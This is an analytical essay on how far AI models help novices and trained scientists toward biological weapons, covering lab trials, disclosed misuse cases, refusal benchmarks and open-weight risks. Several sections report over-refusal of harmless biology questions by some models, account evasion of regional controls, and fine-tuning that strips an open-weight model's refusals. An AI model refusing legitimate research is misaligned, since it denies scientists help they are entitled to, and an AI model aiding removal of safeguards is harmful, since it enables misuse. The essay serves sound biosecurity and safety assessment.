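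That standard is lower than the one in the Soviet example, where staff had to produce a specified weapon reliably and in quantity. An attacker might accept a poor product, many failed attempts and a result nobody else could repeat. But the work would still have to be "good enough" at every remaining step once laboratory work begins, and the phrase doesn't specify how good that is. Few participants in the 2025 trial met even its limited goals, although they had a supplied laboratory.

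In 2025, RAND researchers also argued that safety assessments understate the danger because they exaggerate the need for tacit knowledge. According to Chan and colleagues, the work included a demonstration that leading models could accurately guide a user through recovering a dangerous virus. Hindustan Times reports that two RAND scientists showed in December 2025 that commercially available models could help with the most difficult stage of such work. Accurate guidance matters because it puts into words much of what a beginner would otherwise have to learn from a colleague, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could carry out the steps.

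The RAND demonstration seems to conflict with the trial, in which models of about the same period often led novices to the wrong components. The most likely explanation is that scientists asked the questions in the RAND demonstration. Scientists know what information a model needs and can recognise an answer that makes no sense, whereas the novices had to learn both as they worked. If so, the mid-2025 models could sometimes have given the participants better advice than they did, a possibility that Hong and colleagues also raise. Some of the bad advice would then disappear as users gained experience.

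Part of the disagreement comes from the term "tacit knowledge". *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the small decisions and troubleshooting steps that scientists leave out of published methods. It raises the question of whether AI lowers that barrier or improves only the explicit part of the work. An experienced scientist could explain many of these details if asked, which is not true of manual skill.

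Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts define tacit knowledge as a collection of tips so that they can say better tools overcome it. She is right that this definition leaves out the knowledge of teams and organisations. But settling the dispute about novices requires an estimate of how much a particular task depends on the kinds of tacit knowledge that text cannot convey, not proof that a model can overcome every kind. That dependence probably differs between keeping cells alive for a few weeks and running a factory.

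### Clues from the trial

The LLM group's clearest lead was in cell culture, which relies on careful technique and visual judgement. It had no lead in DNA assembly, which depends more on choices people can make at a computer. Active Site accordingly interprets the results as a sign that models gave modest help with tasks involving tacit knowledge. If the uplift were missing mainly because text cannot teach manual skill, one would expect roughly the reverse pattern.

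Hong and colleagues describe the unaided success rate in cell culture as much higher than anticipated, although it was close to what they had assumed when planning the trial. The rate is surprising mainly if one assumes, as many people do, that beginners need a mentor. Participants also had weeks to reach a fairly basic standard of competence, so the result does not show that beginners could learn more delicate work as easily.

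Participants may have learned some of that technique from video. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single LLM, even though the LLM group used the models more often than any one internet resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn skills such as sterile technique better from demonstration than from text. This supports the view that text has limits, but it also suggests that a mentor may not be the only way to make up for them. Revill and Jefferson (2023) similarly argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, although they also think that discussions of biological weapons often neglect tacit knowledge.

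The YouTube ratings are weaker evidence that the models gave bad advice. A participant could find a video more useful than a model because the model was wrong, because the movement was hard to describe, or because watching was easier than reading. The models were also rated separately, so the ratings do not show that participants valued YouTube above all the models combined. Both groups could watch the same videos, which would have raised success in both and left less for a model to add.

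How much people used the models is another weak clue to why they failed. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image. In Hong and colleagues' analysis of cell culture, neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success. That result fits either poor advice or a lack of manual skill, since more text would not have helped with either. People may also have asked more questions because their cells kept dying, which would hide a real benefit. The estimate was also imprecise, with an odds ratio of 1.39 for heavier use and a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Too few people succeeded at the other laboratory tasks for a similar analysis.

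Between the second and eighth weeks, the LLM group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that models would have helped them. The groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the LLM group's disappointment to limits of the models and not to the difficulty of the work. The models gave bad advice on DNA assembly, so wrong answers were at least part of the reason. Participants may also have found that even a correct answer left the hard part to them.

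Reasoning ability may have mattered even in cell culture. In the internet-only group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed (odds ratio 1.95, interval 1.11 to 3.44), and no other characteristic examined predicted success. The estimate for the LLM group was similar, at 1.84, but its interval was compatible with no effect. This was one of several exploratory analyses, and all the participants had so little laboratory experience that differences in experience were unlikely to predict much. Still, the results are some evidence that novices needed reasoning as well as manual skill, and that access to an LLM did not remove the need for reasoning.

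The evidence favours a mixed explanation. In DNA assembly, wrong choices account for more of the known failures than bench work after the right choices does, and at least some of the wrong ones came from the models. Hand skill probably accounts for a good part of the rest. Chan and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2026 and concluded from controlled laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. That conclusion is still reasonable, but the notebook counts, which came out two months later, mean that the trial's low success rates do not measure the size of those barriers.

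Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help, but a higher success rate could come from better advice, more experienced users or both. Adding a third group, which would follow expert-checked written instructions for the same harmless tasks, would test more directly whether bad advice caused the failures. If that group did no better than the others, bad advice could not have been the main obstacle. If many more of its members succeeded, the remaining failures would give a much better estimate of how much a lack of manual skill holds novices back.

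## Trained users and recorded misuse

People with laboratory experience have advantages over the novices in Active Site's trial. They know which details of a failed experiment to mention, can often tell when an answer makes no sense, and can already do routine bench work. Bad advice and missing skill both contributed to the novices' failures, so a model could help trained people more even if it gave everyone the same answers.

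Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model doubles everyone's chance of producing a sound plan, from 40% to 80%. For a novice with a 5% chance of managing the laboratory work, the chance of passing both steps rises from 2% to 4%. For a trained person with a 50% chance of managing it, the chance rises from 20% to 40%. The relative uplift is the same, but the absolute uplift is ten times as large for the trained person. The example somewhat overstates the trained person's gain, because they would probably have a better than 40% chance of producing a sound plan without help.

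### Numbers of people against ability

The main counter-argument is that highly trained people are few, already capable and rarely malicious. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, whatever their education, Righetti's estimates imply 0.03 capable attackers today among people with doctorates and 0.2 in the much larger group with a first degree in science or engineering. With his hypothetical future model, these rise to 0.06 and 2.2. The larger group accounts for most of the capable attackers in both cases, and for nearly all of the increase.

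However, only people with doctorates can fairly be called few. Many in the larger group also have some scientific training, and bench skills don't require a doctorate. A bioengineering researcher estimates in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy outlet, that tens of thousands of workers have the practical skills for this kind of laboratory work.

The claim that trained people are rarely malicious has better support. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an account of a Swiss initiative involving more than 30 academic institutes, found only one participant who had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. Another had turned down a collaboration because of the risk. Most considered misuse a very small risk compared with other criminal or terrorist threats, and the only large-scale incident they could cite was the anthrax letters of 2001. That attack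 is the best-known exception to the claim, since American investigators attributed it to a senior biodefence researcher with access to a laboratory.

Experts disagree about why attacks have been so rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity mostly to technological limits, and predicts that poorly resourced people and groups will account for most of the risk if the technology becomes widely available. Technological limits may explain why novices rarely attack, but they explain less well why trained people rarely do. Tens of thousands of trained people have faced much lower technical barriers for years and almost none have attacked anyone, so most of them must lack the intent or be deterred by fear of being caught. A model that makes their work easier does not change their intent or reduce that fear.

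*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple mathematical model to examine this trade-off between numbers and ability. The model treats a biological attack as a chain of independent steps and gives each potential attacker a level of "power". Power follows a power-law distribution, so many people have little and very few have a lot. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, which stays near zero at low power, climbs steeply over a middle range and levels off near certainty.

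*Who Should We Fear More* concludes that an attack would probably come from a powerful attacker, even though weak ones are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weaker attackers can quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds.

The table below reproduces the first two results using three invented groups. It gives the expected number of successes if everyone in each group tries once.

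| Group | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 novices, each with a 10% chance at every step | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 100 trained people, each with a 50% chance | 25 | 6.3 | 0.39 |
| One state programme with a 95% chance | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Novices are the most likely source of an attack when it takes two steps, trained people when it takes four, and the state programme when it takes eight. Each extra step divides the novices' expected successes by ten but barely reduces the state programme's.

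If AI made one of four steps certain for everyone, the novices' expected successes would rise from 1 to 10 and the trained people's from 6.3 to 12.5. If novices could not use the AI well enough to benefit, theirs would stay at 1. So whether AI shifts the danger towards novices depends on whether they can use it well, and the novice trials suggest that in 2025 they often could not.

The S-shaped curve also suggests that people in the middle would gain by far the most percentage points at a single step. If a model gave everyone the same small increase in power on a standard logistic curve, someone near the bottom might go from a 1.8% to a 4.7% chance of success, someone in the middle from 50% to 73%, and someone near the top from 98.2% to 99.3%. The person near the bottom would still have the largest relative gain. This could help explain the idea that people with moderate training have the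 most to gain, though it assumes that a model's help works like extra power.

Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 paper concludes in its abstract that weak attackers together pose most of the danger, but only when an attack requires few steps. Montague (2023) leaves out that condition when describing the paper, though it does note the paper's warning that one much harder step could overturn the conclusion about who poses the greatest threat. If laboratory work is that step, an AI model that helps with the other steps would mostly benefit people who can already do laboratory work.

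Cassidy Nelson, one of the paper's two authors, has since criticized AI companies' priorities. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes an article in which Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue that the field focuses too heavily on a lone attacker with a virus and leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw the main threat as a lower barrier for both less-skilled actors and states. Of those surveyed, 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. Because the question combined the present with a forecast, it doesn't show how many believe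 the risk has already risen.

### Protocol-writing trials with PhD-level biologists

Anthropic has measured how much its models help trained people, but only on written tasks. In trials designed by Deloitte, experts with doctorate-level training wrote a detailed protocol for a difficult piece of virus work, some with only the internet and others with a Claude model as well. The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 compares three models, giving the assisted scores and their ratios to the internet-only scores. Dividing each assisted score by its ratio gives the approximate internet-only score.

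| Model | Score with the model | Score with internet only | Ratio | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | about 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | about 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | about 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Opus 4 is the most relevant model for judging the 2025-level models used in the novice trials. Opus 4.5 came out a few months after those trials.

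Part of the jump in scores from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 came from extra time rather than a better model. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, while those in the Opus 4 trial had two, and the internet-only group also did better with the extra time. If the extra time raised assisted and internet-only scores in the same proportion, the Opus 4 group would have scored about 0.62 with four days, and the better model would account for only 5 of the 17 percentage points between the two models. If the extra time added the same number of points to both, the better model would account for about 10. Anthropic correctly compares each assisted group with its own control group, and the ratio between their scores rose by only 8%. The number of critical failures fell more sharply, from 8.36 to 5.8, but without the control groups' figures it isn't clear how much of that decrease came from the extra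 time.

Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average, would be an important sign of increasing capability. Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97, just below the first threshold. In its description of the trial, Anthropic does not say how many people took part. If the group was small, 1.97 would be indistinguishable from a result slightly above 2.

Most of these protocols would still have failed. Anthropic notes that a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, an average of 5.8 per protocol would leave about one protocol in a thousand with none. This estimate probably understates trained users' chances, because an experienced scientist would find and correct some of the errors during the work.

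The trials do not show that experts gain more than other people. In Anthropic's acquisition planning trial, designed for its lower threshold, Opus 4 produced a ratio of 2.53 and a gain of 38 percentage points. With the doctorate-level participants, the ratio was 1.82 and the gain was about 22 points. The comparison is rough because the doctorate-level participants had a more specialised task, scored with a different rubric. It does suggest that any advantage trained people have comes from what they can do with a model's answers, not from a larger improvement in what they write.

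Anthropic also had a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity question Opus 4.5 over two days. Unlike earlier models, it produced some creative ideas that the specialist considered credible, and it made fewer critical errors when an expert asked the questions. This fits the idea that experts get better answers from models, but it is one person's judgement, and Anthropic treats it as a preliminary warning sign.

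The system card is not entirely consistent about how close Opus 4.5 came to the next threshold, which at the time concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic judges in one place that current models are "significantly far away" from it, but says in another that ruling the threshold out was less clear than it would like. It explains that it knows little about such programmes or about how to translate test results into real-world risk, partly because much of the relevant information is restricted. This uncertainty is harder to remove than uncertainty about a test score, because Anthropic could not learn what a state programme lacks by running a larger trial.

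Stronger statements exist about later models, but they concern capabilities beyond those of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview did not cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, one of the model's weaknesses is a poor sense of how complex an experimental design should be. An experienced scientist might recognise that a design is too elaborate to carry out, but a beginner would probably follow it. Anthropic's June 2026 statement about Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers is the company's judgement of the model with its protections removed, so it does not mean that ordinary users could get the same help.

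### What laboratory studies have covered

In December 2025, OpenAI described a study in which GPT-5 proposed improvements to a routine laboratory method, using harmless materials. Scientists set up the experiments, made the suggested changes and returned the results, which GPT-5 used to propose further changes. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the starting method. The study is evidence that a model can suggest useful changes and learn from real results when trained people do the bench work, which is close to the arrangement that sceptics of the novice trials wanted tested.

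The 79-fold figure compares the final method with the original one, so it does not measure uplift. That would require a comparison with what similar scientists achieved in the same time without the model. If nobody had tried hard to optimise the original method, anyone might have been able to improve it a lot. Scientists also chose the problem and supplied a clear measure of success, which would be harder to do in a project with many uncertain steps.

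No controlled laboratory trial appears to have measured uplift to trained users. One difficulty is that trained users differ much more than novices do. The results of a recent graduate and a scientist with twenty years in virology could differ so much that chance differences between two small groups would hide a model's effect. A crossover design would reduce this problem by comparing each participant's performance on one harmless task with a model and another of similar difficulty without it. Half would use the model first, to balance out practice and fatigue. Researchers could record time and the number of attempts as well as success, since skilled people may succeed either way and benefit mainly from speed.

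Such a trial would also need to separate general-purpose models from specialised biological design tools. The War on the Rocks article argues that the specialised tools matter most for designing biological molecules, and that moderately skilled people can already use them for some tasks at which the tools outperform experts. For one common task in drug research, it says the share of designs that work rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025, which greatly reduces the laboratory work a small team has to do. It also says that such tools are unlikely to invent entirely new viruses, and that producing one would still require trained people and the necessary supplies. If the article is right, trials of chatbots alone underestimate how much AI as a whole helps trained people, and restrictions on the largest general-purpose models would do less to limit that help.

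### The five cases Anthropic disclosed

Evidence of what trained people do with models comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved, and said the people are working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm.

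| Who | What Anthropic found | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently civilian researchers proposing work at a military institute | A grant application to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous | Blocked the grant requests, but later helped edit research write-ups |
| A researcher in a credible institution outside the US | Weeks of planning for experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Helped with data analysis, study design and editing |
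| A customer of an unofficial reseller, proposing work at a state-associated laboratory | A grant application to study how certain viruses evade immune defences | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of natural toxins and a system for designing variants, with a stated medical aim | Helped develop both |
| A researcher in a national research programme | Computer-based redesign of toxins, described vaguely in progress reports | Helped with the research and the reports |

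In all five cases, people used Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it, or through accounts that concealed their location. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, but in the first case the operator of the service the researchers used regained access within days. Anthropic does not say whether those researchers found another source for the help that Claude had refused.

The second case is the most relevant to 2025-level models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and the uplift limited, well below what a stronger model would have provided. Opus 5, a model from July 2026, produced the grant application that took about an hour. That speed saves a scientist time, but it doesn't show that the scientist needed the model to write the application, or that the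 proposed experiments would work.

Anthropic now says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives that assurance for current models. The claim about 2025 is consistent with the protocol trials only if writing a much better protocol does not count as meaningful help. That may be reasonable, since the protocols still contained serious errors. But it depends on a judgement about what sophisticated users need, which Anthropic had said it understood poorly.

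The cases also don't establish that anyone was working on a weapon. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying it is impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. All of the research concerned existing threats to public health, and armed forces, including the American military, fund research on infectious diseases to protect their troops. Koblentz would want to examine the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

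The researchers' attempts to hide their location are also ambiguous. Koblentz says they may have wanted to keep the work secret, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or just to use the best tools available. Another specialist told Gounder that the cases are consistent with legitimate scientists trying to get the same help as colleagues in countries where Claude is available. If ordinary scientists in countries where it is not available would hide their location about as often as weapons scientists would, then hiding it is little evidence that someone is working on a weapon.

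A harmless stated purpose is similarly weak evidence of innocence. Anthropic points out that capable attackers have good reason to present their work as medical or defensive, and that open talk of causing harm often indicates a lack of sophistication. The scientists themselves may not know the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A company reading conversations can therefore identify dangerous subject matter much more easily than a dangerous project.

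Anthropic's filters blocked requests mainly in the first of the five cases and restricted the second researcher to weaker models. In the other three, the work proceeded largely without interference, although the subtitle of Gounder's article says that the company blocked five concerning chats. Anthropic says it designed the filters to keep novices from information about known weapons, and that no filter can reliably separate medical from harmful purposes in such specialised research.

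The cases show that trained scientists want AI help with research that could be misused, and that some will go to considerable trouble to get it. They don't show how common this is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples and they come from one company's services. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not report how many had notable potential for misuse. The search covered only institutions that Anthropic already considered a concern, so it gives no rate for biologists in general and no information about lone novices.

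The cases also cannot measure uplift, because nobody knows what these scientists would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic can see the conversations but usually not the laboratory. In the first case, it inferred from later documents that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal, and in the second, it thought the group probably had physical samples. It reports no attack, injury or completed weapon in any of the cases, and describes them as evidence of dual-use research by people who evade its controls, not of an imminent threat that Claude has made worse.

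Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with finding and publishing the cases but stressed that it had done so voluntarily. The number of publicly known cases therefore depends heavily on which companies look for misuse and choose to report it. The lack of similar reports from other developers is weak evidence that their models have no such users.

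## Model safeguards and open-weight models

Anthropic could find those five cases because the researchers' requests ran on servers it controlled. A company with that control can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anthropic's planning trial and Active Site's laboratory trial deliberately left out some or all of these safeguards, so their results can overstate how much help a member of the public would get from the same model.

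In an example with invented numbers, full help from a model without safeguards raises a would-be attacker's chance of passing some step from 10% to 30%, a threefold uplift. If safeguards keep three-quarters of would-be attackers from getting that help, their average chance is 15%, a 1.5-fold uplift. If everyone turned away can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, the average returns to 30%. The value of one company's safeguards therefore depends partly on what other companies release.

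### Layers of protection

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Some also add classifiers, separate models that read the exchange as it happens and block it if necessary. Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples of prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and acceptable uses that come close to prohibited ones. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's advisers thought most of the danger came from repeated help over a long project, so the classifiers were not meant to block every isolated fact.

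Slower monitoring systems review conversations afterwards. They can reveal what the classifiers missed or wrongly blocked, but they cannot stop an answer. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and aims to fix serious ones within days to weeks. Organisations doing legitimate research can apply for exemptions from some blocks, subject to checks on their identity, security and past use.

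Anthropic reports that its testers needed considerable expertise and effort to find a general way past these protections, and that some of the methods they found made the model less capable. The testers found a few methods that might have worked, which Anthropic says it has since fixed. The company expects false alarms to affect only a narrow range of conversations, but its account of the system gives no rate for them.

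### Refusal rates and the cost to biologists

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) compared refusals across 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions for the test, which SecureBio runs. Models should refuse to answer 398 of these questions for an ordinary user, because the questions concern either catastrophic misuse or research that only verified scientists should get help with. The other 144 are harmless, though many deliberately touch on sensitive subjects. Each model received every question ten times.

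Refusal rates on the high-risk questions ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Among the 2025-level models, Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90%, GPT-5 and o3 about 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro around 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day as Opus 4 but without ASL-3 protections, refused 28.1%, which suggests that those protections greatly increase refusals. Because refusal rates differ so much between models, a trial without safeguards overstates the help the public can get from Opus 4 much more than the help it can get from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

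These figures come from single questions with no attempt to get past a refusal, so they may overstate the protection against a persistent user. They also overstate the help that permissive models give, because any substantive answer counted, correct or not. The choice of graders also affects the results. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the high-risk questions in this study and 61.3% when another developer ran the same questions with different graders.

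Safeguards can change quickly while the model's name stays the same. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate held steady. The help available from hosted models could therefore rise or fall with company policy even if capabilities stopped improving.

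Stricter models also refused more harmless questions. Most of the 52 models answered over 98% of these, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest on the high-risk questions, answered only 76.3%. Most of the harmless questions it refused were close to the boundary with dangerous ones, so these refusals are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary biology. Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter on dangerous questions with almost no change in how it handled harmless ones, so greater strictness does not have to mean more mistaken refusals.

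Model safeguards sometimes block working biologists. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Constantinides and Quick asked several models about a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist who wrote the question, marked Opus 5 at 75% and the open-weight models between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and its settings. One question marked by the person who wrote it cannot show how often this happens, but it illustrates why a blocked researcher might switch to an open-weight model.

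Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals, which are easy to recognise and may prompt people to look elsewhere. But wrong answers would also harm legitimate researchers whom the system mistook for attackers. A researcher who gets a refusal at least knows to find another source.

### What the 89.6% figure measures

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with LLMs had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, they say only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. They based this figure on participants' written responses, so someone who never mentioned safeguards would count as having had no difficulty with them.

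It is also unclear what total the 89.6% was calculated from. The study had 57 participants, only some of whom used LLMs, but this figure and the other percentages the researchers give for participants' behaviour all fit a total of 77. Some people were probably counted more than once, perhaps for different task sets.

A bigger problem is that participants were answering test questions, not asking for help with a weapon. SecureBio had left its most hazardous material out of the virology test, and many of the other questions concerned ordinary laboratory problems. The figure could therefore mean either that the safeguards failed or that they correctly allowed most of the requests. It is also weak evidence about ASL-3, because few participants used Opus 4, the only model in the study known to have those protections.

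Novices in that study made large gains on the written tasks while using models whose safeguards were at least partly on, and they rarely complained of being blocked. The safeguards of mid-2025 therefore probably did little to reduce uplift in dual-use practical biology. The figure does not measure the chance of getting a model to help with an explicit plan for an attack.

### Why open weights matter for a plateau

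An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Its developer can train it to refuse unsafe requests, but can't monitor private copies, close users' accounts or force users to install an update. Users can also alter the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI researchers further trained one of the company's own models and brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero, with its general ability intact.

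The risk during a plateau depends heavily on whether models are hosted or available for download. If every model at the 2025 level were hosted, developers could keep improving their classifiers while the models stayed the same, and could withdraw a model that proved dangerous. Once a model of that level is available for download, later safeguards apply only to users who choose to adopt them. A stolen model would create the same problem.

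Strict refusals by one developer do little if a permissive alternative is good enough. Marshall and colleagues found that the most permissive model in their study, which had open weights, gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 high-risk questions. Adding five more models raised the number of questions that at least one model answered substantively to only 388. The remaining question is whether open-weight models are as capable as the protected ones.

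### Open-weight models and the 2025 level

In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag between the best open-weight and closed models at four months, according to the title of an analysis that Marshall and colleagues cite. A year earlier, the usual estimate was six to twelve months. By either estimate, open-weight models would have matched the general capabilities of mid-2025 closed models by the middle of 2026. But the lag may be different in biology, particularly if developers leave biological material out of the training data.

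The best evidence specific to biology comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, released in November 2026, with 12 other open-weight models on tests written by SecureBio. The table lists these results alongside earlier scores for closed models.

| Test | Expert reference | 2025-level models alone | Open-weight models in Reflection's comparison |
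|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 31% | 41.1% on average | 48.3% to 61% |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 49.2% | 43.2% to 59.3% |
| Virology (VCT) | about 21–22% | 43.8% (o3) | Up to 56.4% |

All 13 open-weight models beat the 2025 average on the human pathogen test, and seven beat the 2025 score on molecular biology. On virology, Beam scored 52% and the leading open-weight model scored 56.4%, both well above o3. The comparison is imperfect because some of the tests have changed since 2025. Reflection also used only the 107 virology questions that don't need an image, whereas o3's score is for the full test, where most questions included an image.

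In 2025, Wallace and colleagues had SecureBio run the same four tests on different models, which avoids the problem of changing tests. On average, o3 performed about as well as the version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had altered to be as capable as possible in biology. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that OpenAI had not altered, was only about three to five percentage points behind when it could search the web.

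Open-weight models reached roughly the level of o3 on written questions about practical biology in 2025, and the best of them are now clearly above it. The evidence is weaker for reading laboratory photographs, a skill that may matter a lot to a novice whose experiment has failed. It is also weaker for uplift itself, because none of these comparisons measures whether a novice with an open-weight model does better than one with only the internet. Similar test scores still make similar uplift a reasonable guess.

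### The Beam trial

Reflection's report includes a small trial in which ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. None had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or education beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model. They did no laboratory work. A specialist scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria, and part of the score depended on how far each plan got through the necessary sequence of steps.

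| Group | People who scored zero | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 6.6 |

One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection acknowledges that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift and says that Beam showed a slight safety advantage in this setting.

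The trial cannot support the conclusion about uplift, because it had no comparison group that used only the internet. The zeros do suggest that most people with this background could not get a good plan from either model in an afternoon. But the average novice's result is a poor guide to the risk when one person in ten does far better than the rest. Because the sample was only ten people, the share who would do that well with Kimi K3 could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%.

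Reflection also does not describe removing the models' refusals before the trial. Beam refuses more high-risk biology questions than Kimi K3, so its lower score may partly reflect refusals that a user could later remove with further training. A test without refusals would be more informative because an open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once released.

In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, but they had more time, could also use the internet, and were scored differently. The difference in results therefore does not show that these models are weaker than Opus 4. The short session and its participants' inexperience are more likely explanations, since Kimi K3 scored well above the 2025 level on written tests.

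### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI altered gpt-oss-120b to find out how dangerous the model could become after release. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with AI expertise, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and improve its skill at biology and web search.

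The altered model improved substantially on several tests, partly because it answered questions it had previously refused. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the others, and it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in biology. OpenAI released the original model in August 2025.

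This is a much better test than measuring how often the released version refuses, since refusals are the part an attacker can most easily change. But the extra training data was fairly limited, and someone with better data or tools might get more from the model. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI's threshold for High, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below it. OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT agent as High only weeks earlier, as a precaution, and had no measurement that clearly separated the two levels.

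### Filtering the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could prevent models from learning it. The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about biology with potential for misuse. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on a proxy test of dangerous biological knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

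O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing material back to the models. The filtered models resisted training on up to 300 million tokens of biological text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best existing methods could withstand. That is still little training by industry standards. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a shortage of good data might hinder an attacker more than the cost of computing, but they did not test this.

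Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant scientific abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a document gains less from the model, since they could read it themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because people in the planning trials found plenty of documents and still wrote poor plans. A model that can organise and explain those documents could help even if it had learned none of their contents in training.

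OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss, for which it filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several sets of biological data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model without the same reduction, and saw no clear difference in biology. The two findings are compatible because halving the data on a subject still leaves a large model many chances to learn it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter caught and used models with only 6.9 billion parameters. Beam has about 500 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown publicly that thorough filtering works as well at that size.

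Some developers of specialised biological models also rely on filtering, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that LLMs may help people undo it. Many other biological tools have no comparable barrier. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

### The case for open release

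Open-weight models let researchers examine how they work, test changes to them and find faults without the developer's permission. Work on safeguards depends on this access, and O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could study the effects of filtering. Open weights also spread control of an important technology beyond a few companies. Biologists, including those working on diagnostics and vaccines, can use an open-weight model without the developer changing its rules in the middle of a project.

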